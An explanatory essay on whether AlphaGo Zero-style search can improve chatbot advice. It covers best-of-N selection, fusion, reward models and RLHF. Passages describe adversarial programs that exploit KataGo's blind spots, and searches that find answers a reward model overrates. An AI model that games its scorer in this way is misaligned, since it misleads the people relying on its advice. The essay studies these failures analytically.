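# Can the search methods that mastered Go improve medical, legal and personal advice?

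## How did search beat human experts at Go, and what does advice lack?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Earlier versions of the program first trained on games between people. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, announced that AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion. Its method combines tree search, which explores possible continuations step by step and spends more effort on the promising ones, with self-play, which trains a system on contests against copies of itself.

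People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, about illness, law, money and family. The method DeepMind used to improve Go moves might also improve these answers: generate many candidates, explore where each one leads, keep the best and train on it. This requires a way to tell which candidate is best. Go has a win condition, a rule that decides with certainty, and without extra work, whether a finished attempt succeeded. Advice has no such rule, so a system that searches for good advice has to rank its candidates by a substitute signal, meaning any score that stands in for a win condition, such as a panel's ratings or another model's verdict.

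### A question about a knee

Suppose a person has had pain in one knee for a year and a surgeon has offered to operate. The person describes the pain to a chatbot and asks whether to have the surgery.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings (its parameters) change during training. It takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce an answer. Because the picks are random, the same question can lead to "try physiotherapy first" one time and "surgery is a reasonable choice" the next. Many current models write out working before they answer, but they also produce that working token by token.

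In game-playing terms, the language model is a policy, the part of a system that proposes moves or answers and assigns a probability to each. A value estimate predicts how well things will end from a given position or partial answer, and the plain loop above has no separate component that makes one. A reward is a number that records how well an attempt went. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by acting, receiving rewards, and having its parameters adjusted so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. The reward in Go is easy to define, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but in the knee example somebody first has to decide what the reward measures.

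### How AlphaGo Zero picks a move

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal Go positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 possible moves each turn, so no program can check every line of play. Programs of the early 2010s judged a position by playing random games from it, and their progress stalled below professional strength. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 added neural networks trained partly on 30 million positions from expert human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games.

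The program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, has a single network with two outputs. The network takes the current board and the few positions before it. One output, the policy, gives a probability for each possible move, including a pass. The other, the value estimate, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts who will win. Training starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

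During training the program runs 1,600 simulations before every move. A simulation is a walk down a tree of imagined positions that begins at the real one. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores three figures: P(s,a), the probability the network gave the move; N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried it; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each step of the walk the program takes the move with the highest

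Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where "total visits" counts all the simulations that have passed through *s* and gone on to some move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.

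Take a position with three legal moves, after 16 simulations, with *c* set to 1. The square root of 16 is 4, which gives:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 × 4 / 6 = 0.13 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 4 / 2 = 0.60 | 0.65 |

Move A has the best record, but the next simulation goes to C, because one visit is little evidence about a move the network gave a 30% chance. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the P figures for the moves available from that position. In the last step, called backup, the program carries the network's value estimate back up the path, adding one visit to each move along the way and updating its average.

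Suppose the network gives the new position beyond C a value of −0.35 for the player choosing the move. C now has two visits, and its Q falls to −0.15, the average of 0.05 and −0.35. The formula then gives about 0.39 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.26 for C, so the next simulation returns to A. When the simulations run out, the program picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits or, when playing for strength, picks the most visited move.

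None of these simulations has to reach the end of the game. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games to the finish from the positions they were assessing, but AlphaGo Zero relies on the value estimate alone. Each simulation therefore takes very little computation, and the search has no information beyond the estimates it averages.

### How the search trains the network

The visit counts double as training data. If the search in the example stopped after 17 simulations, its visits would stand at 10, 5 and 2, or 59%, 29% and 12%. The network had proposed 50%, 20% and 30%. Training nudges the network's probabilities towards the search's, so that next time it starts closer to where the search ended up. The value estimate gets a target too, namely the actual winner of the game. In symbols, with π for the visit shares, *p* for the network's probabilities, *z* for the result (+1 or −1)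 and *v* for the value estimate, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. A better network makes the search stronger, the stronger search yields better targets, and the loop goes round again. Silver and colleagues added a gate: a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it took over the production of training games, which came in batches of 25,000.

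In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, and after 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then used a larger network, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, to measure what search contributes. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version that had beaten the European champion (3,144). A gap of 2,130 points implies that the player with search would lose about one game in 100,000, though the scale isn't reliable for gaps that large. The gap also understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from search results in the first place.

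Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The network that better predicted expert moves was the weaker player, which is harmless in Go because the final score shows who is stronger. But if a system told the person with the bad knee something that most surgeons would not say, that person could not tell from the disagreement alone whether the system's answer was better or worse.

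### What the method relies on

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge their program starts with, and the first item is perfect knowledge of the rules. The search needs exact rules to work out the board after each imagined move. For the knee question, exact rules cover only the text. Adding a word to a partial answer gives a known longer answer, so a program can build a tree of partial answers much as it builds a tree of positions. But the person wants a knee that works, or at least a decision they will not regret, and no rule can compute how the knee will be a year after the advice to have the operation. That depends on the joint, the surgeon, whether the person does the exercises, and luck.

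The value estimate is only as good as the results used to correct it. The computer scored each of those millions of games automatically. The researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a fully mechanical rule, because the usual human ways of counting are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. The result of advice about a knee operation takes months or years to arrive, and it is ambiguous. Less pain, more movement, money spent and weeks off work can't be combined into one number unless someone decides how much each matters, and two patients with the same result could reasonably disagree about whether the advice was good. AlphaGo Zero can also return to a position and try another move, but if a patient has the operation and feels better, nobody learns how the knee would have done without it.

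A Go program can also run simulations very quickly. A search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, or a quarter of a millisecond each. A knee operation can't be simulated faithfully without performing one. A program could have a language model play the patient, but the results would only be another model's predictions.

Self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns little from the results, whereas two equal beginners each win some and lose some, and can learn by comparing their wins with their losses. The knee question has no opponent. Two copies of a chatbot could write rival answers, but somebody would still have to supply the missing verdict on which answer won.

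The last requirement is full information. The network's input contains everything that matters about a Go position, and Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games of this sort. The chatbot has only a few sentences from the person seeking advice. It may not have the scan or the list of medicines, or know that the person works on a building site, and the person may not yet have worked out how much risk they can live with. A good adviser deals with this by asking questions, which have no equivalent among the moves in Go.

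Some of these five requirements seem easier to do without than others. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi, which meet all five. *MiniZero* (2023) notes that researchers have since extended AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to improve sorting algorithms. Those problems have no natural opponent, but a computer can check whether a product or a sorted list is correct. Self-play has also produced very strong poker programs, with somewhat different search methods, even though poker players hide their cards. Search can therefore succeed without an opponent or without full information, but all of these successes had exact rules and results that a computer could evaluate.

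### Human partners: the case of Diplomacy

Even a definite verdict is not always enough, as work on the board game Diplomacy showed. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit, so success depends heavily on alliances, which players negotiate in private and can break at will. In "no-press" Diplomacy, a variant without talk, players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

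In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods provably converge on a policy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to games with partners, because many conventions may work and nothing in self-play favors the one humans use. For example, drivers trained only with copies of themselves could all learn to keep left, which would work among themselves but put them on the wrong side of the road in France.

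In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, to play Diplomacy entirely through self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, a lone agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six DORAs, and a lone DORA also underperformed against six agents trained on human data. Each kind of agent was competent among its own kind, which suggests that they had learned incompatible ways of playing.

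The remedy was to keep the planner close to human behaviour. The researchers first train a policy τ to imitate recorded human games, and then let the planner maximise

expected result − λ · D(π‖τ)

where π is the planner's own policy and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has strayed from τ. The number λ is the price of straying. For fixed estimates Q(a) of how well each action turns out, the best trade-off gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose that people choose action X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and that the estimates are 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y. With λ at 1 the planner still picks X 87% of the time. With λ at 0.1 it picks Y 69% of the time. The method, which goes by the name piKL, thus slides between playing like a person and playing to win.

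A year after DORA, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered it in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They also entered agents called Diplodocus, which used this kind of regularised planning both in self-play and during tournament games. An average player in a seven-player game scores about 14%. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the best Diplodocus agent scored 27% and ranked first. The margins of error are wide (three or four points either way), and the researchers caution that the result does not prove superiority over the best human players, but the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is harder to attribute to chance.

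Diplodocus stayed near human behaviour and still played better than the average person it imitated, which is encouraging for advice, up to a point. The term in the formula that raised it above that level was Q, the expected result, which ultimately comes from counting supply centres. Records of good doctors talking to patients could supply an equivalent of τ, but not of Q.

Diplomacy played with conversation comes closer to advice than any other game here. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent that combined a language model with a regularised planner and played anonymously in an online league in 2022. It drew on data from 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included dialogue, with nearly 13 million messages in total. The planner chose Cicero's own moves and the moves to seek from the other player, and the language model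 wrote messages based on that plan. Over 40 games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's language model, however, learned to write by imitating human messages, not through self-play. The researchers judged that simulating whole conversations during reinforcement learning would take an extremely large amount of computation, so they used the pattern of moves in human games to approximate the effects of conversation. They did use the planner to estimate how each candidate message would change Cicero's prospects, and discarded the harmful ones. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the accepted messages to the discarded ones 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gain was real but modest, in a setting where every conversation was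 about a game with known rules and a final score. Cicero also did not consider how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game, whereas a doctor advising a patient about a knee can hardly ignore how the advice will affect their relationship.

### A perfect win signal with blind spots

Even in Go, where every requirement holds, the method left weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo and nothing else. This took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary, which amateurs beat easily, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo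 running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that the researchers estimate to be much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The rules always scored the finished games correctly, but the estimate the network had learned from millions of those results was badly wrong for a kind of position that self-play had presumably seldom produced. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

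More search only partly fixes this. Over 50 games at each setting, the adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and to 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The search averages the network's own estimates, so it can't correct them until it reaches the point where the capture becomes obvious.

An earlier attack by the same team exploited the way games were scored. The adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game, and then won on the mechanical Tromp-Taylor count because some of its stray stones sat inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to treat such stones as dead. A simple restriction on passing stopped the attack, but it shows that an exact scoring rule can still differ from what people mean by winning.

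The ring-shaped weakness has been much harder to fix. KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions that exposed the weakness, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new adversary that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with KataGo at 65,536 simulations per move. They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, but a fresh adversary, with less than 5% of the defender's computing effort, won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 simulations per move. Replacing the network with one of a quite different design did not remove the weakness either, so they ruled out network design as the cause. They point to self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same weaknesses may never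 explore the positions that expose them. This is a suspicion that nobody seems to have confirmed.

The comparison with advice has limits, because the person asking about their knee is not trying to trick anyone. But a search can exploit a scorer's errors even without an adversary. If a program generates thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to find both answers that deserve a high score and answers that the scorer overrates, and the harder it searches, the more overrated answers it can find. In Go, the count at the end of each game corrects the value estimate, at least for the positions that self-play reaches. For advice on the knee, that correction would be missing or would come a year later.

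## Does generating many answers produce a better one?

A chatbot that writes sixteen answers to the knee question still has to choose one to return. All sixteen may be mediocre, in which case no method of choosing will help, or the software may pass over an excellent one. The difference in quality between an average answer and the best one generated is called the headroom. Researchers measure it by grading every answer to see how well a perfect selector, or "oracle", would have done. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), search can expose a lot of headroom, but benefiting from it requires a reliable selector.

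### Five ways to use more computation

There are several ways to spend extra computation on the knee question:

- Best-of-N sampling draws N independent answers, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. The score may come from a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons or ratings to predict which answer people would prefer) or from an AI judge, a language model that grades answers.
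- With voting there is no score. The software returns whichever answer comes up most often.
- Tree search scores unfinished answers. It extends a few promising openings, drops the rest and repeats until some answers are complete.
- In sequential revision the model writes one answer, criticises it and rewrites it, as many times as the budget allows.
- Fusion feeds several finished answers back to the model, which writes a new one from them. If one draft describes the exercises well and another explains the risk of infection after surgery, the fused answer can include both. Best-of-N sampling would have to give up one or the other.

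Voting, which means generating many answers and choosing the most common, works well on arithmetic. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A single attempt is usually wrong, but the right answer will almost always be the most common among 32 attempts. If the model instead makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the vote will usually pick that mistake. The most common answer is therefore the best one only if the model's errors are spread across different answers.

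### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Best-of-N sampling has a simple formula. Say that the answers to one question vary in true quality with a standard deviation σ, and that the scores have a correlation *r* with true quality. If scores and quality are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score), then returning the top scorer gains, on average,

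r · σ · E(N)

over a single answer. E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score sits E(N) standard deviations above the average score, and each of those is worth only *r* standard deviations of quality. In units of σ, the gains are:

| Answers generated | Perfect selector (r = 1) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
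| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

If the answers about the knee have a standard deviation of 10 marks out of 100, using a perfect selector to choose from sixteen of them raises the expected mark by nearly 18. A selector whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the marks raises it by 3.5.

The benefit of generating more answers shrinks quickly. With perfect selection, going from 4 answers to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and adding that much again takes 100 answers in total. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) proves a similar limit without assuming exact bell curves: even a perfect selector's expected result can't exceed the average by more than a constant times the spread times √(ln N). A weak selector limits the result much more than a small sample does. Matching what a perfect selector gets from four answers takes about 32 answers at *r* = 0.5 and about four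 million at *r* = 0.2.

The *r* in this formula is the correlation among answers to the same question, and it is easy to get wrong. A scorer tested on a large mixed collection may look accurate because it can tell good answers to easy questions from bad answers to hard ones, yet be nearly useless at ranking sixteen competent answers about one knee. The formula also assumes that the straight line continues up to the highest scores, where an intensive search finds most of its candidates. If the line bends down there, more sampling makes the answers worse, which is called overoptimisation.

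### Selection with the marking scheme in hand

Sampling many answers can help a great deal when the selector is good. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric, a list of weighted grading criteria. A fixed model wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each question, a judge model scored them against the rubric, and a second, larger judge graded the top-scoring answer. The selected answers beat a single answer in all 32 combinations the researchers tried. The mean gain was 7.8 points with 4 answers and 17.2 with 40, while the average quality of the candidates barely changed, so the improvement came from selection. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2 between 4 and 40 answers, close to the 2.1 that the normal formula predicts.

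The selector chose answers using the same rubric that the final grader used to score them. No such rubric exists for a new user's question about knee pain. These results are therefore better read as evidence that the candidate answers differ in ways a rubric can detect than as a forecast of how much a deployed chatbot would improve.

### Selection without it

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work by further training the openly available model Qwen3.5-397B. They compared best-of-N sampling, beam search (a simple kind of tree search), sequential refinement, fusion and other methods on open-ended tasks, giving each the same token budget. The best candidate in the pool kept improving as they sampled more, but the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality, and selection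 was close to random at every budget.

Reward-model selection recovered about 15% of the headroom and fusion about 40%, according to Chen and colleagues, who credit the figures to a companion paper led by Davide Romano. Under the normal formula, the share of headroom that a selector recovers equals *r*, whatever the number of samples. Recovering 15% therefore corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15, which is worse than the weakest column in the table above.

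This helps explain the contrast with the rubric experiment. In a separate test on legal questions, Chen and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the verdicts of four legal experts. When a model gave each answer an overall grade, its grades correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.35. A method that drew up criteria from a reference answer and then checked the new answer against them reached 0.78. These correlations were calculated across different questions, so they can't be put straight into the formula, but they indicate that much of a good judge's ability comes from having something to check against.

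Fusion avoids the problem of ranking complete answers, although the model still has to decide which parts to keep. In the setting that Chen and colleagues call N = 4, the model writes three drafts and one further call merges them. This raised Thomson's score on all eight sets of tests they report. The smallest gain was 1.42 points, on factual accuracy, and the largest was 8.77, on tax questions, from 44.04 to 52.81. On queries written by legal specialists, probably the closest of the eight to ordinary advice, the score rose 1.86 points from an already high 89.21. An outside evaluator, Vals AI, ran the three tests with the largest gains, so those results are less likely to reflect developer bias.

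More drafts did not help much. When the researchers doubled the number of drafts from four to eight, scores stayed flat or fell on four of the five groups of tests. They take this as a sign that the merged answer does not use the contents of the extra drafts.

Fusion also helped the original Qwen model much more than it helped Thomson, by an average of 6.1 points against 2.0. A single answer from Thomson averaged 71.9, slightly above the 71.2 that the original model reached with fusion, and used about a quarter of the computation per question. So a developer who can train the model may get most of the benefit by training it once, without running fusion on every question. AlphaGo Zero's training also built the gains from search into the model, but it had the winners of finished games to correct it.

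### Sixty-four answers that mean the same thing

Another experiment found the problem in the candidate answers themselves. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) had three small models, with two to three billion parameters each, write up to 64 answers per prompt for 250 prompts. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests and chat.

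Since two essays never match word for word, the researchers couldn't find the most common answer by counting identical ones. Instead, they used a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then grouped the embeddings and returned the most central answer of the largest group. For maths problems, they grouped only the final answers.

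On 200 maths problems, voting among 32 attempts raised the main model's accuracy by 8.5 points, from 59% to 67.5% (the 95% interval for the gain is 4 to 13 points). On open-ended prompts, the largest gain for any of the three models was 0.30 on a judge's ten-point scale. Voting made no measurable difference on questions that have a known answer but need it written in prose.

All 64 of the main model's answers to the open-ended prompt "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in the considerations they listed. Across 120 such prompts, 97% of the answers to a typical prompt fell into a single group. For the same model before instruction tuning, the largest group held only 38%, so Ahmed and Elafifi suspect that the tuning made the answers more alike. Their comparison can't prove this, because the untuned model's writing was also much worse.

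The obvious way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, compared with the usual 1.0, the answers did vary more, but the quality of a single answer fell by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only about 0.17 of that, leaving the result 0.64 points below a single answer at the usual setting. Ahmed and Elafifi did not try other ways of getting variety, such as rewording the question or asking the model to argue from different starting points. Those seem more promising for advice, where answers written from a surgeon's and a physiotherapist's point of view might differ in substance.

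### Why the two studies blame different steps

According to Chen and colleagues, good candidate answers exist but the software can't find them. Ahmed and Elafifi find little difference between the candidates. Both could be right about their own systems, but it matters which explanation applies to advice.

Model size may explain this, since Thomson's parent model has over a hundred times as many parameters as the small ones, but the evidence is thin. Ahmed and Elafifi checked a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts and found its answers just as bunched. Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled the score of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, also instruction-tuned, on medical questions, from 26.4 to 52.3, using a rubric-guided beam search. The search could not have done this if every continuation the model proposed were equally good.

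The tasks differ too. Ahmed and Elafifi used short general prompts, including brainstorming and creative writing, on which a single answer already scored between 7.6 and 7.9 out of 10. A tax question has particular facts and rules that an answer can include or miss, so I expect answers to vary more in quality and a grader to be able to detect the differences.

Tools may contribute to the fusion gains. Models in the Thomson tests had search or other tools only where a test provided them, and two runs that read different documents tend to write different answers. The small models had only what they learned in training. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues do not report the gains separately by tool use.

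The measure of diversity looks like the most important difference. Two answers about the knee may share their structure, tone and nine-tenths of their content, but only one includes the warning that a knee that suddenly locks needs prompt attention. An embedding would probably put them in the same group, but a rubric could give them very different scores. Ahmed and Elafifi concede that their measure mixes form with content, so it overstates how similar the answers are in substance. They also had the judge score only the answers that some method selected, so they never measured how good the best of the 64 was. They did show that voting by meaning and plain voting for the most central answer do equally well, but both methods select typical answers.

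Thomson's developers rely on AI judges for several of their evaluations, and those judges make errors. If sixteen answers were equally good and a judge's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-scoring answer would appear about 5 points better than average. No selector could recover those points, because no answer is actually better than the others. Some of any measured gap between the best candidate and the average is probably this kind of noise, so the steady improvement of the best candidate is weaker evidence than it looks.

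The reported gains are also closer in size than they sound. A gain of 0.30 on a ten-point scale is about 3 points out of 100, and six of the eight fusion gains on Thomson were 3.12 points or less, though the scales aren't strictly comparable. I'm moderately confident that candidate answers to advice questions do differ in ways that matter, usually in a sentence or two rather than in the overall recommendation, and that neither voting nor current reward models are good at identifying those sentences.

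### Revising the same answer again and again

Sequential revision often stalls in practice, although it should escape the limits of independent sampling because each attempt can build on the previous one. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, tested three methods with three models on three sets of olympiad maths and game problems. One critiques and revises an answer. Another summarises the work so far and answers again from the summary. The third, recursive self-aggregation, keeps a pool of answers and repeatedly fuses small random groups of them into new ones.

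The researchers looked for attractors, sets of answers that a method rarely leaves. On average across the 27 combinations, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. For the looped form of fusion, the rate ranged from 61% to 89%. The researchers suggest that a model tends to reuse any reasoning in its prompt, and a prompt full of earlier answers contains a lot of it.

Settling into an attractor is harmless if the answer is right. To estimate how often it is wrong, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same problem that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of the pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other contained at least one correct answer. So at least 7.7% of the attractors trapped the model in wrong answers to a problem for which it found a correct answer in another run.

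Switching between two different models during the process cut the share of runs entering attractors by 21.2 percentage points, presumably because the models don't always get stuck in the same places. The share of problems answered correctly was also 3.3 percentage points higher than with independent sampling using the same amount of computation.

A program could check the answers to all of these problems, so the researchers could tell a trap from a solution. A person reading the fifth revision of advice about their knee has no such check and can't easily tell whether an answer that has stopped changing is a solution or a trap.

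Outside information seems to make revision more useful. Zhang and colleagues had a judge read an answer alongside its rubric and pick one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list. The judge then wrote feedback without access to the rubric. A single revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, the judge had used the rubric to choose what needed fixing.

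### Tree search on text

Of the five methods, tree search is the closest to AlphaGo Zero. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaLLM, an early example that works on text. AlphaLLM combined a language model with tree search and learned critics, then trained the model on the better solutions the search had found. The tests used maths problems with known answers. They showed that this cycle of searching and training can work on text when someone can check the final answer, but they did not cover advice.

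Story writing has no correct answer to check against. In *COS(M+O)S* (2025), Tobias Materzok let a small language model search over possible plot developments, guided by a value estimate that favoured moderate surprise and penalised incoherence. Small tests with human readers and AI judges suggested that they preferred the plots found by the search. But this is an easier task than giving medical advice, because a story is meant to be enjoyed, while a patient may enjoy reading surprising advice that doesn't help them.

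Scoring partial text is harder than scoring complete text, because the scorer has to predict how the rest will turn out. Beam search faces this problem because it discards all but a few continuations at each step. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On medical questions, the largest search raised the score from 52.2 to 66.0 with the better of two judges. On science questions, a single direct answer scored 55.1, and every version of the search scored lower. The smallest search scored 40.5 with the weaker judge, even though both judges had the rubric. A poor choice early in a beam search discards continuations that would have ended well, which can't happen in best-of-N sampling because it scores only complete answers.

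More search can also make results worse. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that beam search beat best-of-N sampling on maths problems when the budget was small but fell behind when it was large. On the easier problems, beam search's results got worse as the budget grew from 4 attempts to 256, apparently because it began to favour steps that the scoring model wrongly rated highly. Chen and colleagues saw a related failure on open-ended professional tasks, where step-by-step scoring made the candidates more alike and left less variety to choose from at the end.

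### Exam questions and real questions

Medicine seems to offer a way around these problems because it has large collections of exam questions with answer keys. A typical question describes a patient and lists a few options, one of which is correct. Voting works on such questions because a program can count how many of the generated answers chose each option. Researchers can also train a selector on them and immediately check its choices against the key. Med-TIV (2026), for example, trains a model to consult medical texts while it checks another model's reasoning, and its tests used medical questions with known answers.

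Whoever wrote the exam question not only supplied the answer key but also chose the relevant facts, included them all and made sure that one option was clearly better than the rest. Nobody has done this for the person with the bad knee, whose question may have more than one sensible answer. A reply can also contain the correct option and still fail if it buries a warning in the sixth paragraph or frightens someone away from treatment they need.

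Good exam results show that a selector can recognise correct medical reasoning, which good advice needs, but not that it can rank sixteen medically correct replies to one worried person. A strong model's replies would mostly be medically correct, so the selector would usually have to choose among correct ones.

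## What happens when a learned preference model picks the winner?

The reward models that pick winners in best-of-N sampling learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Someone reads two replies to the knee question and marks the one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices on many questions, a neural network learns to give higher scores to the kind of reply people picked. It can score a new reply in a fraction of a second, so a program can use its score where AlphaGo Zero used the count at the end of the game.

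### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has one score, *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the model scores a reply that recommends physiotherapy and explains when to reconsider surgery at 1.2, and a blunter reply at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of people will prefer the first. If a rater prefers it, training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks the blunt reply, training narrows the gap by a larger amount, because the model had given that choice only a 31% chance. Across all the comparisons, training reduces the sum of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). The Elo ratings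 that Silver and colleagues used for Go programs follow the same formula in different units.

The scores measure how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If 90% of raters slightly prefer a friendlier reply, it scores well above a colder one, even if the colder one contains a warning that would spare a few readers serious harm. The formula also gives each answer a single score. When half the raters want a firm recommendation and half want the options laid out, both styles score about the same, although every rater has a clear favourite.

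Besides best-of-N sampling, developers use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its scores serve as rewards for training the language model to write high-scoring answers. RLHF usually includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, similar to the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play.

### AlphaGo trained on impressions

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, argued in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a poor substitute for the way AlphaGo learned. In his thought experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, people pick the one they prefer from each pair of Go positions. About 100,000 of these comparisons train a reward model, and AlphaGo then learns to reach positions that the model scores highly. Karpathy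 expected this to go badly because people's impressions of a position can be misleading, and because the program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scores highly. His original post, excerpted on Simon Willison's blog, calls the reward models behind chatbots "just a vibe check".

Experience with Go mostly supports him. The network that learned to predict human moves played worse than the self-taught one, and KataGo's value estimate had a blind spot even though it was learned from actual game results. An estimate based on 100,000 impressions would presumably have more blind spots, and there would be no final score to correct them.

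Still, a search can make up for a crude scorer when it has exact rules to work with. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a scoring function largely designed by hand. It looked many moves ahead, so it often reached positions where a piece had been lost or the king was trapped, and those are easy to score. A Go program trained on Karpathy's comparisons might also beat the people who supplied them, if it searched deeply enough. But a deeper search on the knee question only produces more text for the same reward model to score.

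The analogy with Go understates the value of pleasing the reader. A pleasing Go position is worthless unless it wins, but a pleasing answer is often partly useful because people can't act on advice they don't understand. They are good judges of whether they understand it, though much worse judges of whether an operation will help.

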